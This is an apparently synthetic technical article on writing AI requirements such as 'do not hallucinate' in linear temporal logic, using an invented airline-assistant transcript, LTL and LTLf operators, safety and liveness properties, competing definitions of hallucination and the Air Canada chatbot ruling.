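# Writing "do not hallucinate" and other vague AI safety requirements in temporal logic

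## Temporal logic and what it needs from a requirement

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order in which things happen. A statement in ordinary propositional logic describes one moment, as in "the door is open and the light is on". Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so one statement can describe a sequence of moments, as in "the door stays shut until somebody enters the code". The best-known temporal logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a single line of steps.

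In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) took the operators for "always" and "eventually" from tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future, and used them to prove that programs behave correctly. He wanted them mainly for programs such as operating systems, which run without halting and so never produce a final result to check.

Engineers now use LTL to specify hardware, software, robots and business processes, and some researchers want to use it for products built on language models. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives examples of customer-service rules, including "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." That rule translates into LTL almost word for word because it names two events and their order. "Do not hallucinate" and "do not express unwarranted confidence" name no events. To write either as a formula,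 someone must first define the steps of a conversation, the facts that can be true or false at each step, and the patterns of those facts that break the rule.

### An airline assistant in six steps

Businesses have a reason to care about such rules. Alamdari and her co-authors recall a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. In the invented transcript below, an airline's assistant answers a customer's questions and can open pages of the airline's website.

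| Step | What happens | True at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant opens the fare page, which supports claim a: the fare includes a bag | `sup(a)` |
| 1 | It states a | `say(a)` |
| 2 | It flatly states claim b: customers can claim refunds after the flight. It has opened no page on refunds | `say(b)` |
| 3 | It opens the refund page, which contradicts b | `con(b)` |
| 4 | It answers a question about seats | `seat` |
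| 5 | It corrects b | `fix(b)` |

The six rows form a *trace*, the recorded sequence of steps in one run of a system. A *step* is one position in the trace, and the person writing the specification decides how much it includes. In one example, Alamdari and colleagues treat each sentence of a model's output as a separate step, with an empty input for each sentence after the first. The airline transcript mixes sentences with tool calls.

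The right-hand column lists *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are either true or false at each step. A proposition is false at any step where it isn't listed, so `say(b)` is false at step 1 and `sup(b)`, "the assistant opens a page that supports b", is false throughout. The brackets are only part of the names. LTL has no variable that stands for "any claim", so a rule about every claim needs one copy per claim.

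A *labeller* fills in that column. It is a program, model or person that decides which atomic propositions are true at each step. Alamdari and colleagues' examples include classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models. They define a labeller as a function from the inputs and outputs so far to a set of propositions. The labeller needs the earlier steps because they can affect which propositions are true now. If the assistant says at step 5 that refund requests must arrive before departure, that is a correction only because of what it said at step 2, so a labeller that reads only step 5 will miss it.

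In traditional monitoring the propositions are fully observable. For example, a sensor reports that the light is red. With free text, a labeller has to judge whether each proposition holds. If it wrongly marks the fare page as support for b, the error carries over to every formula that mentions `sup(b)`, and checking those formulas won't reveal it. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their checking procedure never reports a false violation, but the proof assumes a labeller that makes no errors.

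### The operators

The syntax is short. Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are:

- ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), φ ∨ ψ (or), and φ → ψ (if φ then ψ), which is false only where φ is true and ψ is false;
- G φ (always), F φ (eventually), X φ (at the next step), φ U ψ (until), φ W ψ (weak until) and O φ (once).

Many papers write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X. Pnueli's paper had only F and G; the others joined later.

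A formula is true or false *at a step*, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) gives compact definitions for traces that end. The table states these definitions in words and adds the usual one for W. It also uses a third claim, c, that pets may travel in the cabin. Nobody in the transcript mentions pets, so `say(c)` and `sup(c)` are false at every step.

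| Formula | True at step i if | On the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ is true at i and at every later step | `G ¬say(b)` is false at step 0 and true at step 3 |
| F φ | φ is true at i or at some later step | `F fix(b)` is true at step 0 |
| X φ | there is a step i+1, and φ is true at it | `X say(a)` is true at step 0; `X fix(b)` is false at step 3 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | `¬fix(b) U con(b)` is true at step 0; `¬say(b) U con(b)` is false there |
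| φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is | `¬say(c) W sup(c)` is true at step 0 |
| O φ | φ is true at i or at some earlier step | `O sup(a)` is true at step 1; `O sup(b)` is false at step 2 |

All of these operators except X include the present step. `F say(b)` is therefore already true at step 2, where the assistant is stating b, even though "eventually" in ordinary English tends to mean later on. Pnueli also included the present, and listed this among the ways his system differs from the tense logic he had borrowed.

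Operators become useful when one nests them. For example, the requirement that the assistant correct b once it has seen the contradiction can be written in two ways. `G(con(b) → X fix(b))` requires the correction at the next step. The transcript violates this version, because the contradiction comes at step 3 and step 4 is about seats. `G(con(b) → F fix(b))` requires the correction at some point afterwards, and the transcript satisfies it. Both are fair renderings of "the assistant must correct its mistakes", and the English wording leaves it unclear which one its author meant.

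"Until" needs more care than the rest. φ U ψ has two parts: φ holds up to the moment when ψ comes, and ψ does come. φ W ψ keeps the first part and drops the second. In symbols,

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

φ U ψ = (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ

The choice between W and U changes the result for claim c. Suppose the assistant should not state c until it has opened a page that supports c. With W, the transcript passes because the assistant never states c. With U, the formula `¬say(c) U sup(c)` is false because no supporting page ever appears, so the assistant fails for not looking up pets even though nobody asked about them. Rules phrased with "not until" nearly always need W. For claim b, the choice makes no difference. Both `¬say(b) U sup(b)` and `¬say(b) W sup(b)` are false because the assistant states b at step 2 without having opened a page that supports it.

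U and W are also easy to misread because they put no condition on φ once ψ becomes true. "She waited until noon" suggests that she then stopped waiting, but φ U ψ allows φ to stay true. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), the first study of what users get wrong about LTL, found several misconceptions among researchers and learners. It tested them in four rounds over two years, using written surveys in three rounds and asking participants to think aloud in the other. It asked about both English sentences and particular traces to separate misreading the notation from misunderstanding what the notation means.

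### Looking backwards

O is one of several past-time operators. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) defines O from "since", the past-time counterpart of "until", and then uses O to define "historically", the past-time counterpart of "always". Pnueli left out past-time operators because he found the future ones convenient and adequate for his proofs.

Past operators are the natural choice for claims and their sources, because the question is what came before a statement. The formula `G(say(a) → O sup(a))` means that whenever the assistant states a, it has opened a page that supports a, either at that step or earlier. At every step except step 1, the left side is false, so the implication is true. At step 1 the left side is true, and `O sup(a)` is also true because `sup(a)` holds at step 0. The implication therefore holds at all six steps, and the trace satisfies the formula.

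The same formula fails for b because `say(b)` is true at step 2 and `sup(b)` is false at steps 0, 1 and 2. Later steps can't change this, even the correction at step 5.

O makes this formula easier to read, but the future operators can express the same requirement. Evaluated at step 0, `G(say(b) → O sup(b))` and `¬say(b) W sup(b)` are true of the same traces, those where the assistant never states b or where a page supporting b appears no later than when the assistant first states b. Most readers will find the version with O closer to the thought "it had a source".

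### Conversations end

The standard definitions of LTL cover infinite traces, which suit a system meant to run indefinitely, such as an operating system. But a conversation ends when the customer closes the window, and there is no step 6. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi complained that AI researchers often applied LTL to finite traces with little discussion of what changes. Their paper kept LTL's syntax and worked out how the meaning of formulas changes on finite traces. The result is usually called LTLf, and the definitions in the table above are for finite traces.

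The largest change is to X. The last step has no next step, so X φ is false there for every φ. At step 5, `X seat` and `X ¬seat` are both false, although exactly one of them would be true on an infinite trace. Many authors therefore use two operators. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, calls them strong next and weak next. At the end of a trace, strong next is false and weak next is true. If the airline conversation had broken off after step 3, `G(con(b) → X fix(b))` would be false with the strong operator and true with the weak one. Either can be right, but with the strong operator an assistant fails the requirement even if it had no chance to make the correction, and with the weak one it passes even if it hangs up as soon as it finds the contradiction.

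In the table, a plain X is the strong operator, but *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), which defines a file format for specifications, uses a plain X for the weak operator and X[!] for the strong one. A formula copied from one tool into another can therefore change its meaning at the last step of a trace without any warning.

For F the change is a deadline: whatever has to happen eventually has to happen by the last step. Cut the transcript off after step 4 and `F fix(b)` is false. On the infinite reading those five steps would settle nothing, because the correction might still be on its way. Where the trace ends is therefore part of the requirement. If the airline sends a correction by e-mail the next morning, it counts only if the specifier decided that the e-mail belongs to the same trace. (A program that watches a conversation in progress cannot yet know where the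 end will be, and it needs a third verdict besides satisfied and violated.)

Weak until keeps its meaning on finite traces. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) defines φ W ψ as true on a finite trace if φ holds until ψ holds or until the trace ends.

Some familiar formulas lose their usual meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ is always true from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both reduce to "φ is true at the last step". Suppose a specifier wants the assistant to keep reminding customers that it is a machine, and applies G F to a proposition for the reminder. An assistant that gives its only reminder in the last line of an hour-long conversation will satisfy the formula. Nesting inside an implication keeps its usual meaning, so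 `G(con(b) → F fix(b))` still means what it seems to mean.

An older workaround is to make the finite trace infinite by repeating its last step forever, as computer scientists have done with programs that terminate. This doesn't affect F φ when φ is a plain proposition, but it distorts X. In the airline transcript, the assistant would keep correcting b forever, so `X fix(b)` would be true at step 5.

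### What a single run leaves out

LTL describes what happened in one run. De Giacomo and Vardi note that linear formalisms like it cannot express that an action was possible, because they cover only the runs that take place, not the ones that might have. In step 2, part of what is wrong with the flat statement about refunds is that the assistant could have opened the refund page first, as it did a moment later. LTL has no operator for "could have", so a specifier who cares about this has to turn the possibility into a fact of the run, for instance with an atomic proposition for "the refund page is available". The labeller then has to decide when that proposition is true.

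There are other kinds of limits. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example that no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces with an even number of steps, though few requirements on an assistant will need such a formula. A more awkward limit is that atomic propositions are either true or false, while an assistant can sound more or less sure of itself. Other temporal logics handle this by comparing numbers. A requirement on how often confident statements turn out to be right concerns many conversations at once, and needs a logic with probability or with operators for what a system knows.

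### Safety and liveness

A temporal logic specification can be split into two kinds of property, which differ in when a violation can be detected. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that are now standard. It defines a property as the set of infinite traces that count as acceptable.

Every violation of a *safety property* contains a "bad thing" that happens by some finite point and cannot be undone later. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates P has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates P for every continuation β. `G(say(b) → O sup(b))` is an example. Steps 0 to 2 of the transcript are such a beginning, because the assistant has stated b without support and nothing it does from step 3 on can change that.

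A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace α has a continuation β such that αβ satisfies P. `F fix(b)` is an example, because however long the assistant has left b uncorrected, it can still correct b at the next step. So the assistant violates `F fix(b)` only if the conversation ends with b never corrected. Because the end of a finite trace can settle a violation in this way, De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite traces.

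Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they use until as an example. `¬fix(b) U con(b)` combines the safety property that no correction comes before the contradiction with the liveness property that the contradiction eventually comes. Without the liveness property, U becomes W.

A specifier can often turn a liveness property into a safety property by adding a time limit. "The assistant eventually corrects b" is a liveness property. "The assistant corrects b within two steps of seeing the contradiction" is a safety property, because once two steps have passed without a correction, nothing later can undo the violation. The transcript just meets that limit. With a limit of one step, it would have failed at step 4, and a program could have reported the failure at that step.

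A "safety" property in this technical sense does not necessarily make an AI system safer. `G ¬seat`, "the assistant never answers questions about seats", is a safety property, but it does not protect customers. "The assistant eventually corrects b" is a liveness property, and it could stop a customer from flying first and claiming the refund afterwards. An assistant that refuses every question about refunds satisfies `G(say(b) → O sup(b))`, but its customers still do not know when to claim.

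## Deciding what "hallucination" and "unwarranted confidence" mean

"The assistant must not hallucinate" is vague in three different ways, and each calls for its own repair.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true. More careful checking won't settle the disagreement, so someone has to choose a definition.

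Picking a definition still leaves borderline cases. If the assistant may state only what follows from its source, it is unclear whether it may say "It's a warm day" when the source gives a temperature above 22°C. Van Deemter (2024) raises this example in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, and he met similar cases when he asked experts to annotate advertisements. Some texts contained details that the input made very likely but did not imply. Others contained puffery such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which he encouraged the annotators to let pass because nobody could easily prove it false in court. The specifier has to decide which of these statements to allow and put that decision in the labeller's instructions. Writing the requirement in LTL does not make it more precise, since a formula that mentions `sup(a)` is as vague as the labeller's idea of support.

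The requirement also leaves some situations out. Two of the six steps in the airline transcript are tool calls, and it is unclear whether an assistant can hallucinate by opening a page. Liu and colleagues think an action can count. In their example, an agent that has to press "Submit" on a payment form with only confirm and cancel buttons tries to click a submit button that doesn't exist. The requirement also doesn't settle whether the correction at step 5 makes up for the error at step 2. The specifier has to add another rule for that, since a better definition of "hallucinate" won't answer the question.

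### Four readings of "hallucinate"

According to Liu and colleagues' history of the term, researchers in machine translation first used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Researchers on summarisation kept the source as the standard. Later, when models began answering questions from memory, many researchers compared the answers with the world instead. Four readings are now in use:

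- A hallucination is a false claim. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives "plausible yet nonfactual content" as the broad understanding of the term.
- A hallucination is a claim that the available sources do not bear out, even if it happens to be true.
- A hallucination is a claim that contradicts those sources.
- A hallucination is a guess presented as knowledge.

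Van Deemter objects that existing definitions lump together errors that carry different risks. His test case is a program that has to put three facts into words: x is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and its prices are low. Two of the faulty outputs he considers are "x is a veggie restaurant", which is compatible with the input, and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts it. Dušek and Kasner (2020) call it hallucination when the output doesn't follow from the input, and omission when the input doesn't follow from the output. Both faulty outputs therefore get both labels, so the labels don't distinguish them.

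Ji and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. This separates the veggie restaurant from the Norwegian one. But "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" both count as extrinsic, although only the first omits the cuisine and price given in the input.

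Van Deemter's replacement asks whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. Suppose the airline's fare page lists a cabin bag and a seat as included, and suppose neither text contradicts itself. His types then look like this:

- Type 0, well matched: "The fare includes a cabin bag and a seat."
- Type 1, too weak: "The fare includes a cabin bag."
- Type 2, too strong: "The fare includes a cabin bag, a seat and a meal."
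- Type 3a, independent: "The fare includes a meal."
- Type 3b, contradictory: "The fare includes no bag."

He also sets aside outputs that are empty ("x is Italian or not") or that contradict themselves ("x is a veggie steak restaurant").

An airline assistant doesn't have to recite the whole page, so type 1 is usually harmless, and of the two questions, only whether the output follows from the page matters. A ban on unsupported claims rules out types 2, 3a and 3b. Banning only contradictions would rule out just 3b, and an assistant could still promise every customer a meal.

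Van Deemter acknowledges that the scheme ignores whether the output is true in the world, and that it applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. When a model answers open questions from memory, it is hard to say what the input is. If all the training data counted as the input, every claim would count as supported, because the data contradict each other and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The input is easier to identify for an assistant that opens web pages, because its transcript shows which pages it had.

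Even so, pages can be incomplete, outdated or in conflict with one another. Liu and colleagues want every definition of hallucination to specify three things: a *reference world* that fixes what counts as true, a *view* of the part of that world the model can see, and a *conflict policy* for sources that disagree. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. They present this definition as covering all the earlier ones, but it fits poorly with the ban on unsupported claims. In one of their examples, a model gives a population for Freedonia, a fictional country. The retrieved document doesn't mention a population, so the claim is unknown and doesn't count as a hallucination, although a summarisation researcher would have counted it as one.

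A specifier can get the stricter result by declaring the source complete, so that anything it omits counts as false. This is reasonable for a list of what a fare includes. It would be strange for the airline's page on an airport, which might not mention a pharmacy even if the airport has one.

### Errors that sound certain

On the reading about guesses, the fault lies in how the assistant states a claim rather than in the claim itself. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without suitable qualification. They argue that if every error counts as a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, and models are not good at telling which of their answers are wrong. In their simulation, a model that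 gets 25% of its answers wrong can reduce this to 5% only by withholding 52% of its correct answers. If only confident errors count, the model can still give those answers and hedge them.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the same restriction, on the ground that a flat error gives the reader no reason to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The authors also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. (Some researchers go around the problem: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, study why models guess by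 analysing an abstract set of errors.)

Yona et al. and Kim et al. both require the claim to be wrong as well as confident. A specifier can drop the requirement that it be wrong and ban any guess presented as knowledge. Customers shouldn't rely on a refund deadline that an assistant made up, even if it happens to be right, and this ban covers that case.

Kim and colleagues then classify wrong answers by asking the question again while varying its wording, the instructions and the text-generation settings, without adding any information. If any variation produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a *confabulation*. If none does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the case counts as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

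They tried this on two sets of factual questions with two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the labels became stable at about ten paraphrases. The division has some practical value, since seven existing methods that rely on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2–4% of the confabulations.

The classification is awkward to use in a specification, though, because it labels the question rather than the answer that somebody received. A flat, false answer can be labeled "expressed uncertainty" because the model admitted ignorance when the researchers asked the question differently. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4% and the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, on the same questions. Knowing that another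 prompt would have produced a more modest answer is useful for diagnosing a model, but it doesn't help a customer who read the flat one.

### Four claims, four verdicts

The following claims, which the assistant states without hedging, show how much the readings differ. Claim a comes from the transcript, and claims d, e and f are new.

| Claim and circumstances | False? | Unsupported? | Contradicts the source? | Guess presented as knowledge? |
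|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the fare includes a bag. The page confirms this, and it is true | No | No | No | No |
| d: the flight takes two hours. The assistant has opened no page on flight times, but it is true | No | Yes | No | Only if the model was unsure |
| e: check-in closes 40 minutes before departure. The page gives 40, but the airline has since changed it to 60 | Yes | No | No | No |
| f: online check-in opens 48 hours before departure. The page gives 24, but the airline has since changed it to 48 | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the model was unsure |

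The readings agree only on claim a. A ban on false claims prohibits only e, which the other three readings allow. If the specifier follows Kim and colleagues and bans only confident falsehoods, the result here is the same, because the assistant hedges none of the four claims.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend the oddest-looking verdicts, those on e and f, in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They imagine a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This answer was wrong by the end of 2024 but matched the training data, so they classify it as a failure of *factuality*, not a hallucination. In another example, a document places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, they count that as a hallucination, although the games did take place in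 Paris.

They separate hallucination from factuality for two reasons. First, the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when uncertain hallucinates less but gains no knowledge, whereas giving it up-to-date documents improves its factuality. Second, the checks differ, because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and people may dispute that authority. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and judges a response against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

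The argument about checking is strong when the evidence is a page in the transcript. It is weaker for training data, which outsiders can rarely search. Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

### What the Air Canada ruling turned on

A company that picks the wrong column can lose a legal case even though its logs show no violations. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British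 Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the airline relied on a conflict policy in which the page overrides the chatbot. Such a policy makes sense inside a specification, because the airline knows which of its texts is authoritative, but Rivers did not expect a customer to apply it.

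The chatbot's claim was false and contradicted the page, so it was an error under both of those readings, but the airline would need to check for different things next time depending on which reading it used. Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires, among other things, a statement that is "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading" and a lack of reasonable care in making it.

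"Untrue" is close to the definition of a hallucination as a false claim. If a customer relied on the 40-minute limit in claim e and missed the flight, a check for unsupported claims would find nothing wrong, yet Rivers held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The requirement of reasonable care arguably favours the ban on unsupported claims. If an airline can show that its assistant states only what the airline's own pages support, it has some evidence of care, and the dispute is then about whether anybody kept the pages up to date. The tribunal didn't have to decide such a case. The ruling also shows nothing about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked.

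"Misleading" covers more than any of the four readings. Van Deemter discusses half truths, such as when someone boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. Similarly, an airline assistant could truthfully say that the airline offers bereavement fares, and have a page to support it, but leave out that the customer has to apply before flying. Van Deemter suggests a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions as a starting point for defining such cases. However, he thinks no existing system for judging what follows from a text could detect them, and he expects substantial disagreement if people try to label them.

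### Three readings of "unwarranted confidence"

"Do not express unwarranted confidence" is also vague because it does not specify what warrants confidence. The standard could be the model's own probability for the claim, the evidence shown in the conversation, or how often claims worded that way turn out to be true in the long run.

Researchers who compare the wording with the model's own probability call the match *faithfulness*. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" into two assertions, the second of them less decisive. Each assertion A gets two numbers between 0 and 1: dec(A), for how decisive the wording is, and conf(A), for how confident the model is. For an answer with N assertions,

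faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures conf(A) by sampling more answers from the model and taking the expected share that do not contradict A. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measures dec(A) by how decisive people perceive A to be.

The score is a poor fit for a ban on unwarranted confidence. Suppose an answer contains ten assertions. In nine, decisiveness matches the model's confidence exactly, but the tenth is stated without hedging (dec = 1) although the model's confidence is only 0.4. The answer still scores 1 − 0.6/10 = 0.94, even though the customer may have asked only about the tenth assertion. If the tenth were instead hedged too heavily, with dec = 0.4 and conf = 1, the score would also be 0.94. To forbid overconfidence, a specifier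 should therefore check each assertion separately and count only cases where dec(A) exceeds conf(A) by more than a chosen margin.

This reading also permits any error that the model repeats reliably. For Yona and colleagues, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call the errors that remain "honest mistakes", and only better knowledge can remove them.

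If the evidence in the conversation is the standard, the specifier needs a scale for evidence as well as one for wording. Medicine has such scales, but models use them badly. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that the grades a model stated did not reflect the strength of the evidence for a claim, so a specifier should be wary of asking the model how good its evidence is. An estimator could recover that strength from the model's internal states, but simple word statistics did better, so the estimator was mostly detecting the claim's vocabulary.

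The model's own probability can't replace a grade of evidence either. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) varied the evidence that models received and found that stronger evidence could significantly raise both their stated confidence and the confidence measured by sampling. But the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to words did not properly follow changes in how credible or specific the evidence was. For an airline, two grades may be enough, based on whether the assistant has opened a page that supports the claim.

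These standards give different results on the same four claims. Suppose reruns of the model agree with each claim as often as the table shows, and the person writing the specification allows a margin of 10 percentage points for unhedged wording.

| Claim | Reruns that agree | Stronger than the model's own probability? | Stronger than the evidence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, supported and true | 99% | No | No |
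| d, unsupported but true | 95% | No | Yes |
| e, supported by an outdated page and false | 99% | No | No |
| f, contradicting the page yet true | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The comparison with the model's own probability also fills the gaps in the earlier table by showing that f was a guess presented as knowledge and d was not. So anyone who defines hallucination as guessing has already written one version of the ban on unwarranted confidence.

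The table has no column for the long-run rate, the standard behind calibration, because a rate can't be used to judge a single claim. Three of these four unhedged statements are true. A rate of 75% would be poor for unhedged statements, but four are far too few to establish a rate.

### Could one transcript show a violation?

LTL describes single runs, so it matters whether one run contains the evidence of a violation. Claim b, the refund claim from the transcript, is a good test because the assistant states it at step 2 and opens the page that contradicts it at step 3.

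| Reading | Can the transcript alone show a violation? | When it shows for claim b, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| False | No | The airline's actual rules |
| Unsupported by the sources | Yes | Step 2 |
| Contradicts the sources | Yes | Step 3, if pages opened later count |
| Guess presented as knowledge | No | Reruns of the model |
| Stronger than the model's own probability | No | Reruns of the model |
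| Stronger than the evidence shown | Yes | Step 2 |
| Stronger than the long-run rate of truth | No | Many conversations with known outcomes |

An unsupported claim can be identified as soon as the assistant makes it, but only if the transcript records all the information available to the assistant. If the airline put its refund rules in hidden instructions and the transcript leaves those out, a well-supported claim will look made up.

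The timing of a contradiction depends on the view, in Liu and colleagues' sense. If the sources are the pages opened so far, the assistant contradicts nothing at step 2, and claim b never breaks the rule. If the sources are the whole website, the assistant breaks the rule at step 2, but a reader who has only the transcript can't know this until step 3. In the three-valued scheme of Alamdari and colleagues, the verdict would be "not violated or satisfied yet" at step 2 and "violated" at step 3. If the assistant had opened the refund page first, the violation would have shown at step 2.

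Step 3 does not establish that b is also false, because the airline's page could be wrong, as it was for claim f, where the assistant was right. The transcript can show that a claim is false only if the specifier decides that the airline's pages are always correct. The ban on false claims then becomes a ban on contradicting the pages.

A reading marked "no" in the table may still be expressible in LTL, because a labeller can use more than the transcript. A labeller with access to the airline's current rules can mark b as false at step 2, and a formula can then include that fact like any other. A labeller could also rerun the model after every claim and record whether the answers agree, which would take perhaps ten extra answers per claim, judging by the number of paraphrases in Kim and colleagues' experiments. This approach fails for the long-run rate, because a labeller could not mark the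 rate as too low at any step of claim b's transcript.

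## Choosing the facts to observe and the unit of time

The shortest translation of "do not hallucinate" is `G ¬hallucination`. LTL accepts any name as an atomic proposition, so the formula is well formed and a program can check it. But the formula only specifies that `hallucination` is never true. The labeller, who decides at each step whether it is true, still has to choose one of the four readings, settle the borderline cases and find the evidence.

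Suppose the labeller is a language model with the instruction "mark any hallucination", and the program reports a violation at step 2 of the airline transcript. The airline learns that the model marked step 2, but not whether the claim was false, unsupported or just oddly worded, so it doesn't know what to repair. A different labeller could lead to the opposite result with the same formula and transcript.

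Alamdari and colleagues recommend a division of labour in which models label individual events and the logic handles the patterns that the events form. This helps only if each event is smaller than the violation. For the airline assistant, five kinds of fact go a long way:

| Fact | Proposition | Evidence one can quote | Usual labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant states b | `say(b)` | The sentence | A model that extracts claims |
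| The assistant opens page r | `open(r)` | A line of the tool log | The log itself |
| A page it opens supports b | `sup(b)` | The passage, next to the claim | A support checker |
| The assistant hedges b | `hedge(b)` | The hedging words | A word list or a model |
| The assistant corrects b | `fix(b)` | The old sentence and the new one | A model that has the earlier steps |

In the transcript, `sup(a)` means that the assistant opened the fare page and that the page supports `a`. The log shows whether the assistant opened the page, but a labeller has to judge whether the page supports `a`. A separate `open(r)` lets a reviewer see which of the two a labeller got wrong. None of the five propositions mentions hallucination. An unsupported claim is now a pattern that the logic can detect, namely `say(b)` with no `sup(b)` at that step or before.

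### What makes a good proposition

A labeller must be able to decide each proposition from the trace so far. "The assistant will correct b later" fails this test. It is also unnecessary, because `F fix(b)` already expresses it. The trace must also contain the relevant events. According to *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), when checks on running systems fail, the monitor is typically right about the trace it receives, but the trace omits the failure. An airline would have this problem if its log recorded the address of the refund page but not the text. A labeller could then decide `open(r)` but not `con(b)`, at least after somebody had edited the page.

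The airline transcript marks `sup(a)` as true at step 0, one step before anybody mentions a. In a real conversation, nobody knows at step 0 which claims will follow, so the program has to store the fare page and fill in the label for step 0 when the assistant states a at step 1. Filling in the label late does no harm, because the assistant can't break the rule about a before it states a.

Each label should also come with a quotation that supports it. Kekatos and colleagues complain that automated fact-checkers usually give a verdict without recording which document they based it on, so confident mistakes look exactly like correct answers. *LogicGuard* (2025), which applies LTL rules to agents in Minecraft and in simulated households, keeps its rules interpretable by using propositions for physically meaningful events. In a game the event itself is the evidence, but in a conversation the evidence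 has to be a quotation.

Rewording a claim shouldn't change its label. "You can sort out the refund once you're home" states claim b just as the original sentence does, so `say(b)` should be true for both. According to Kekatos and colleagues, fact-checking programs routinely match claims with differently worded ones, but nobody has stated a criterion for when such a match is correct. Researchers can prove that some classifiers give the same output when words are replaced with any of their listed synonyms. No comparable guarantee covers a genuine quotation that leaves out its qualifying sentence, which is probably the greater danger on a page of refund rules. A specifier can at least test the labeller on a dozen paraphrases of b and a few similar sentences that don't state b, such as "customers can ask about refunds after the flight".

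Finally, the proposition must not restate the verdict in different words. `unjustified(b)` and `misleads_customer` have the same problem as `hallucination`. As a rough test, a person who has never read the requirement should be able to apply the label. For example, anybody can tell whether a sentence contains "probably" without knowing that the airline bans unhedged guesses.

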